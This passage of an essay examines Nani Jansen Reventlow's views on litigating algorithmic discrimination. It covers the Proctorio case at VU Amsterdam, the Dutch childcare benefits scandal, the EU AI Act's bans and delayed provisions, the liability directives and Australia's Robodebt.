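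Anti-racism organisations do not all agree. The European Network Against Racism (ENAR) argues in *Equality Data* that discrimination is very difficult to tackle without measuring it, and that EU law allows states to collect such data if people provide it voluntarily and states follow data protection rules. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2021) also complained that the lack of data makes it harder to design and assess measures against racism.

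In litigation, the objection is strongest where bias is visible only in the results for thousands of people. A welfare algorithm might use postcodes, family size and past debts, none of which records ethnicity, and still flag one ethnic group far more often. Without some record of ethnicity, a claimant can show that the inputs look suspicious but not what effect they have. In its own welfare strategy, published in the same year as her article, the DFF wanted litigators to secure assessments of a system's discriminatory effects before and during its use. Such assessments would normally need some record of ethnicity.

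Her position is easier to defend as an objection to a permanent government register than as an objection to a voluntary survey or a test with a limited sample. Some cases need no ethnic statistics, because the link to ethnicity is in how a system screens people. In 2024 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that ING bank had discriminated on grounds of ethnicity, after three customers complained that its automated checks flagged people with non-Dutch-sounding names as potential terrorists.

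### Robin Pocornie and the exam software

Robin Pocornie, a Black student at VU Amsterdam, could not point to such a visible rule. During the pandemic her university used Proctorio, a program that monitored students through their webcams while they sat exams at home. It repeatedly failed to detect her face, and she took exams with a bright light shining on it. She complained to the Institute, which gives opinions on discrimination but cannot impose fines or award damages, as Cursor explains in *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute*.

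Under equality law, a claimant must first present facts that suggest discrimination. If she does, the other side must prove that it did not discriminate. Pocornie could not examine the software, so the Institute let her rely on general evidence, as the CJEU allows in such situations. In December 2022 it decided that there was a presumption of discrimination, based on research showing that face detection works less well on darker skin and on the undisputed fact that she had had trouble with the program.

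The Institute found the university's evidence in reply inadequate. An outside study commissioned by the supplier was not public, and the university's login data did not compare her properly with other students. The Institute gave the university ten weeks to produce better evidence. She was the first person to establish a presumption of algorithmic discrimination before the Institute, according to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights' *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022).

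In October 2023 the Institute found that the software had not discriminated against her. The university had persuaded the Institute that her problems had other causes, including a poor internet connection and her glasses. But the Institute also found that the university had racially discriminated against her by leaving her complaint untouched for seven months, according to Ad Valvas' *VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint*. The university apologised.

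Jansen Reventlow (2023) responded that week in the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant. Her column, *Why we should believe Black women more than we believe tech companies*, accused the Institute of using supposedly neutral reasons to explain away automated racism. She cited a recent test by the broadcaster RTL Nieuws in which Proctorio had also failed to recognise Black faces properly. The column does not mention that Pocornie won the second part of her complaint.

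Her headline demand goes further than the law. The presumption already relieved Pocornie of having to prove how the software worked, but the other side must be able to rebut it with a specific explanation. According to Proctorio's *Response to RTL Nieuws*, Pocornie got into all but one of her fifteen exams within a minute, and her glasses caused a two-minute delay in the other. The company has an obvious interest in this account. Still, a program can work worse for Black students in general without being the reason one student had trouble logging in, and an individual complaint is mainly about what caused that student's trouble.

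Jansen Reventlow had a stronger argument when she criticised the university for buying the software without checking it. The Institute excused this because of the pressure of the pandemic and the supplier's assurances. The British Court of Appeal had been stricter in the Bridges case, where it held that police had breached their equality duty by accepting a manufacturer's word. Pocornie now campaigns for bias audits, which would address the general question her case left open. These audits also require somebody to record how a system performs for people of different skin colours.

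### Who decides what a case is for

By the time she wrote about Pocornie, Jansen Reventlow had shifted her focus from choosing good cases to asking who should choose them. She told Politico in 2021 that people who see all automation as progress are disconnected from the reality of "automating racism", according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Europe’s artificial intelligence blindspot* (2021). At Systemic Justice she set out to learn what affected communities wanted to fight.

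Systemic Justice first identified just over 1,000 groups in Europe working against racial, social and economic injustice. Technology was less prominent in its report on their priorities than Jansen Reventlow had expected, even in areas such as policing and welfare where officials use it heavily. The organisation then expanded the list to 3,000 groups and interviewed 40 community activists. The activists described racial profiling and surveillance in daily life, and harm at schools, job centres and borders, often because authorities shared information between databases, as she explains in the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Nani Jansen Reventlow, the Founder of Systemic Justice*.

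She concludes from the interviews that technology plays a key role in worsening social problems. This is plausible, since people often cannot see the software behind a decision. But the interviewers set out to ask about technology, whereas the first survey let groups name their own priorities. Many groups may simply consider housing or police violence more urgent.

Jansen Reventlow argues that white-led organisations and academics dominate digital rights, her former field, and are "divorced from the realities" of the harm, while communities describe the same problems in different words. She proposes community-driven litigation, in which the community chooses the issue and decides what it wants from the case. She distinguishes this from consulting people about a case that lawyers have already designed.

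The DFF has moved in the same direction. Up to the end of 2020, four of its 44 grants went to groups focused on a particular disadvantaged community. In 2024, 11 of 25 did, and only four went to digital rights organisations. The change brings in different cases, such as one in Slovakia where the problem was too little technology. The fund supported a Roma girl who could not follow online lessons during the pandemic because the state had not ensured that she had internet access and equipment. A court ruled for her in 2023, an appeal court reversed the decision in 2024, and her lawyers appealed again.

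Litigation has a smaller place in her most recent work. *Radical Justice*, published in Dutch in 2024 and in English in 2026, takes its title from Angela Davis's definition of radical as "grasping things at the root". Jansen Reventlow (2025) repeated the definition in her Martin Luther King Lecture, where she told the audience that people should do what suits their skills and need not all march, chain themselves to oil tankers or bring strategic cases. She also said that many celebrated victories rest on "so-called losses" and on organising that attracts little attention, whereas in 2020 she had used lost cases mainly as a warning.

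This makes it easier to justify a case that a community wants but will probably lose, though others may still have to live with a bad precedent for decades, as same-sex couples did after Baker. A lawyer who looks only for a winnable precedent may also pursue the wrong goal. Derrick Bell, who had litigated school desegregation cases in the US, argued in 1976 that civil rights lawyers kept demanding racially balanced schools when many of the Black parents they represented wanted better ones.

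A client's interests can also work against the wider aim of a case. A migrant who sues over an ankle tag wants it removed, and if the Home Office removes it, she has good reason to stop. The case then ends without a judgment that might have helped everyone else with a tag. Her lawyers cannot properly press her to continue, because the decision to settle is hers. An organisation that can complain in its own name, as Privacy International did to the regulator, avoids this problem. But the organisation then decides what the case is for, and Jansen Reventlow wants communities to decide that.

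## The limits of court cases and their relation to the EU AI Act

Judges need a rule to apply. In her January 2020 lecture, Jansen Reventlow distinguished between litigation that defines safeguards and litigation that enforces red lines. A safeguards case concerns what fairness, transparency or human oversight requires when an organisation is allowed to use a system. A red line is a use of AI that the law should forbid altogether. Even the SyRI judgment was about safeguards. The court stopped the system because the legislation did not protect people enough, so the state could try again with a better law.

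### Who draws the red lines

Jansen Reventlow was surprised that litigators hardly discussed red lines. One of the few proposals she had found came from Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which suggested a full or partial ban on applications with "an untenable potential for harm". She thought society, including ethicists, first had to decide where the lines lie, and lawyers could then ask courts to enforce them.

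Some of the cases she followed support this order. In the Bridges appeal, Liberty wanted a ban on police facial recognition, which no legislator had enacted, and the judges required better safeguards instead. In Digital Rights Ireland, the Court of Justice set its own limit on blanket data retention, and it has been changing that limit since 2020.

She returned to the subject later in 2020 in *US Corporations are talking about bans for AI. Will the EU?*, written with Sarah Chander, then a policy adviser at EDRi. The European Commission had just closed a public consultation on regulating AI, and IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had stopped or suspended some sales of facial recognition. They argued that the people whose rights AI is most likely to violate should help decide where to draw the red lines. Jansen Reventlow later applied the same idea to lawsuits in the form of community-driven litigation.

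Jansen Reventlow also worked on non-binding standards. According to the Berkman Klein Center, she contributed to *Unboxing Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 recommendation by the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights. Its ten steps for governments include human rights impact assessments, independent oversight and remedies for victims. She also helped with the 2023 follow-up, *Human rights by design*, which identified three trends that keep European states from fully applying human rights standards to AI.

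In January 2021 about 60 organisations called for binding rules by signing EDRi's *Civil society call for the introduction of red lines* (2021), which named SyRI among the systems that target poor people. The EU AI Act of 2024 then set red lines in Article 5, which now prohibits nine practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases.

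The signatories had wanted the Act to go further. They asked for a ban on biometric mass surveillance in public places, but the Act bans only real-time identification for law enforcement, with exceptions. They wanted to end predictive policing, but the Act bans only predictions that a particular person will commit a crime, and only if the predictions are based solely on profiling or personality traits. Systems that determine access to welfare count as "high-risk", so authorities may use them under certain conditions.

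A new SyRI would therefore be lawful in principle, but claimants could still argue that it amounted to social scoring. The AI Act's ban on social scoring covers ratings of people's behaviour or characteristics that lead to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, and SyRI let officials combine 17 categories of data. This would be red-line litigation as Jansen Reventlow described it, with legislators setting the line and a court deciding whether the system crosses it.

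### The data-sharing law after SyRI

Legislators can also undo court rulings. Jansen Reventlow called this "not an uncommon phenomenon" when discussing the American death penalty, and by 2021 she feared it would happen to the SyRI judgment. Ten months after that judgment, the lower house of the Dutch parliament had passed a bill on data sharing between public bodies and private companies. In openDemocracy's *Government algorithms are out of control and ruin lives*, she warned that the bill would allow more algorithmic profiling than SyRI had and called it an "Orwellian nightmare".

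The Senate approved the bill only in 2024, after the justice minister dispelled the doubts of the liberal party D66, as the IT news site Computable reported. Two of the SyRI claimants, the trade union FNV and a council representing benefit recipients, had opposed it. The law took effect on 1 March 2025.

The act applies to four existing partnerships, which deal with organised crime, money laundering, criminal assets and complex care and safety cases, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024). With some exceptions, the partners must tell people when they exchange data about them. A further act, the *Wet van 26 juni 2024*, gives parliament a say before the government adds more partnerships. This is more limited than a general successor to SyRI would be, although Blokker thinks some newer Dutch policies may be even more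 invasive.

Strictly speaking, parliament did not reverse the judgment. Legislators can respond to a ruling about safeguards by passing a new law with more safeguards, but they cannot remove the principle behind the ruling, because Dutch courts must set aside statutes that conflict with the European Convention on Human Rights. Still, anyone who thinks the new safeguards are inadequate has to bring a new case and prove it. Safeguards cases may be easier to win than red-line cases, but legislators can also get around their results more easily by passing new laws.

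### Late redress in the childcare benefits scandal

Jansen Reventlow's openDemocracy article was mainly about the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The state pays part of working parents' daycare costs, up to 90 per cent for people on low incomes, and parents must repay whatever the tax authorities decide they should not have received. The Dutch data protection authority found that the system the tax authorities used to look for fraud singled out parents because of their ethnic origin or dual nationality. Families had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Jansen Reventlow cited an estimate that 46,000 parents were wrongly accused and reported that handling all the claims could take up to ten years.

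The algorithm selected parents for checks, but the "all-or-nothing" approach that Blokker describes ruined them. If the authorities suspected fraud, they reclaimed a whole year's benefit, sometimes over a clerical error. Parents challenged this in court, but the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, upheld the strict approach for years, until October 2019. This is an awkward example for Jansen Reventlow's argument, because people brought cases under existing law and the judges sided with the state.

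Officials have now assessed nearly all the parents' claims, according to the state secretary's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), but many parents are still waiting for compensation for additional damage. They can claim it through a government website or by telling their story to a foundation called SGH, which then calculates an amount. Four out of five choose SGH, although its offers take about three times as long.

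SGH settles about 300 claims a month. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that it would have to settle at least 675 a month for the government to offer extra compensation to everyone entitled to it by the end of 2027. At the present rate, this would take until 2029, which is still within the ten years Jansen Reventlow mentioned. Meanwhile, the government is revising the scheme's rules. Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026) reports that a bill it sent to parliament in October sets out the steps and deadlines more clearly.

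Courts are still deciding who else the state harmed. In a judgment published on 25 November 2026, the district court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of a parent affected by the scandal. The children brought the case themselves, according to *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, a set of questions to the government by the MPs Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026).

### Context in the AI Act

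In the same article, Jansen Reventlow criticized the draft AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in April 2021. She thought it neglected the context in which people use a system. She wrote that "even a perfectly working tool of oppression is still a tool of oppression," whatever companies may promise about its accuracy. She also objected that the draft gave people harmed by a system no direct way to seek redress.

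The criticism about context was only partly fair. The draft already classified systems by their use, so the same software could be high-risk when it ranked job applicants and almost unregulated when it sorted holiday photographs. But most of the duties fell on developers, who often know little about the settings where others will use their systems.

Article 27 of the final Act partly addresses her point. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before they first use a high-risk system, they must assess its impact on fundamental rights. The assessment must cover how they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm it could cause and how people will oversee it. They must then notify the regulator of the results.

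Article 27 of the EU AI Act does not oblige deployers to consult the affected groups or to abandon a system if the fundamental rights impact assessment shows likely harm. A benefits agency could record that its fraud checks will fall mainly on migrant neighbourhoods, list some precautions and go ahead. Equality law might stop the agency, but only if somebody sued.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. (The proposed changes to the GDPR are in a separate part of the Omnibus package, still under negotiation.) Organisations may now reuse parts of their data protection assessments for Article 27. The amendments also matter for the dispute about data on race, because organisations that build or use AI may exceptionally process sensitive data, including ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct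 bias. These organisations must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. This allows a limited test for bias without the permanent register that Jansen Reventlow feared, but for most organisations the test is voluntary.

### What affected people can use now

The Omnibus also postponed much of the Act. In December 2026 the provisions that matter most for her two criticisms stand as follows:

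| Provision | What it does | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | Prohibits nine practices | Eight bans since February 2025. The ninth, on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material, since 2 December 2026 |
| Article 27 | Requires a rights impact assessment | From 2 December 2027 |
| Article 85 | Lets anyone complain to a regulator | Since 2 August 2026 |
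| Article 86 | Gives people a right to an explanation | Formally since 2 August 2026, but it depends on rules that start on 2 December 2027 |
| Article 110 | Lets approved organisations sue on behalf of consumers | Since 27 July 2026 |

Article 85 of the AI Act lets an organisation complain without having suffered any harm itself, which is useful to campaigners. But the regulator only has to take the complaint into account in its work. The GDPR lets people take a data protection authority to court if it fails to deal with their complaint, whereas the AI Act contains no such right.

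Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* is more promising. It entitles people to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of "the main elements of the decision taken". It applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, even if an employee makes the final decision, so authorities could not avoid it by pointing to a human caseworker, as they do with Article 22 of the GDPR.

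The Omnibus did not change Article 86, but it postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. For uses such as welfare, credit, recruitment and migration, those rules start in December 2027. Someone who demands an explanation under Article 86 today will probably be told that no system is legally high-risk yet.

Systems already in use have more time to comply, and those intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030. A bank's scoring model that is on the market before December 2027 may never have to comply unless its design changes significantly. Older systems are the most likely to have harmed people already, so this exemption makes the Act much less useful to current victims.

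The legislators justified the delay mainly by the lack of technical standards for companies to follow. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note since updated, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the required standards by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU only gave itself more time. The delay satisfies neither Raposo, who considers the Act too demanding, nor Jansen Reventlow, who found the draft too weak.

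Article 110 of the AI Act comes closest to the strategic cases that Jansen Reventlow wanted civil society to unite around. It adds the Act to the laws that approved organisations can enforce in court for a group of consumers. But these organisations can sue only traders, so benefit claimants and asylum seekers cannot use this procedure against the state. For now, the organisations can also enforce little beyond the bans and some transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. These duties have applied since August, according to the law firm note *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The first collective cases may therefore be about "nudification" apps or undisclosed chatbots rather than the welfare systems she had in mind.

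### The two liability directives

None of these articles gives victims a right to damages. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make claims for damages easier. Under it, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases they could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output, so that the claimant did not have to prove the link. The directive would have helped people like the Houston teachers, who could not examine the model that rated them. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

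The new Product Liability Directive survived, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers products sold after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not at fault. Courts can order disclosure and presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

These rules would be valuable in cases about automated decision-making, but the directive does not cover the harm involved in most of them. It allows claims for death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage, damage to property and the loss of personal files, but not for discrimination, invasion of privacy or financial loss alone. A cyclist hit by a self-driving car is well protected, but a parent whom a risk model wrongly flags for fraud would have to show something like diagnosed depression, and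 prove that the software was defective and had caused it.

### Preventing harm or suing afterwards

The childcare scandal is a strong argument for regulators to act before harm occurs, since compensation cannot give families back the years they spent in debt. The organisations that signed EDRi's letter wanted democratic oversight and clear rules before anyone deployed the technology. The European Commission considers existing law insufficient because people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a result, which makes it hard for them to tell whether it treated them unfairly.

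Jansen Reventlow does not oppose regulation, and wrote in 2021 that litigation must be combined with engagement with legislators. Her case for the courts is strongest when new rules are late or incomplete. Fraser and Stardust (2025) reach a similar conclusion about Australia in *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*, for which they interviewed 20 litigators, policy advocates and scholars. They note that the government's plan for mandatory rules on high-risk AI stalled in early 2025, and conclude that Australia must rely at least partly on enforcing existing law.

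The main example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that spread people's annual income evenly over the year to check whether they had received too much welfare. Many people's earnings varied, so it produced false debts. Critical tribunal decisions, an ombudsman's report and a Senate inquiry did not stop it. After a class action, the government agreed to repay more than 751 million Australian dollars and withdraw over a billion dollars' worth of debt notices. Because the parties settled, the case created no binding precedent.

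Robodebt also shows why an AI law cannot replace older laws. Its central calculation was simple arithmetic, and the EU's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A similar system in the EU would probably fall outside the AI Act, but the GDPR and the Convention would still apply.

One barrister told Fraser and Stardust that such cases mean "retrofitting" old laws, since lawyers have to use tools that judges or parliaments made for other purposes. This is harder in Australia than in Europe because Australia has no federal charter of rights. One litigator had to rely on property law to stop the government from taking the phones of people in immigration detention.

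The people interviewed, whom the researchers found through their own networks, disagreed about how much litigation can do. Unsurprisingly, those who had worked as litigators were the most enthusiastic. David Lindsay, a law professor, objected that lawsuits come after the harm and achieve only incremental change. Another participant thought people need them "in the meantime", until better regulation arrives. Fraser and Stardust accept that courts deal better with concrete injuries to individuals than with collective harms such as algorithmic discrimination.

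But a lawsuit can lead to regulation even when the claimant loses. An abortion clinic in Melbourne sued the city council for failing to stop people from harassing its patients and staff. Politicians had been refusing to create protected zones around clinics, arguing that the council could already deal with the problem. The court found that the council had no duty to act, so the politicians could no longer make that argument, and the clinic's lawyer says the defeat cleared the way for reform.
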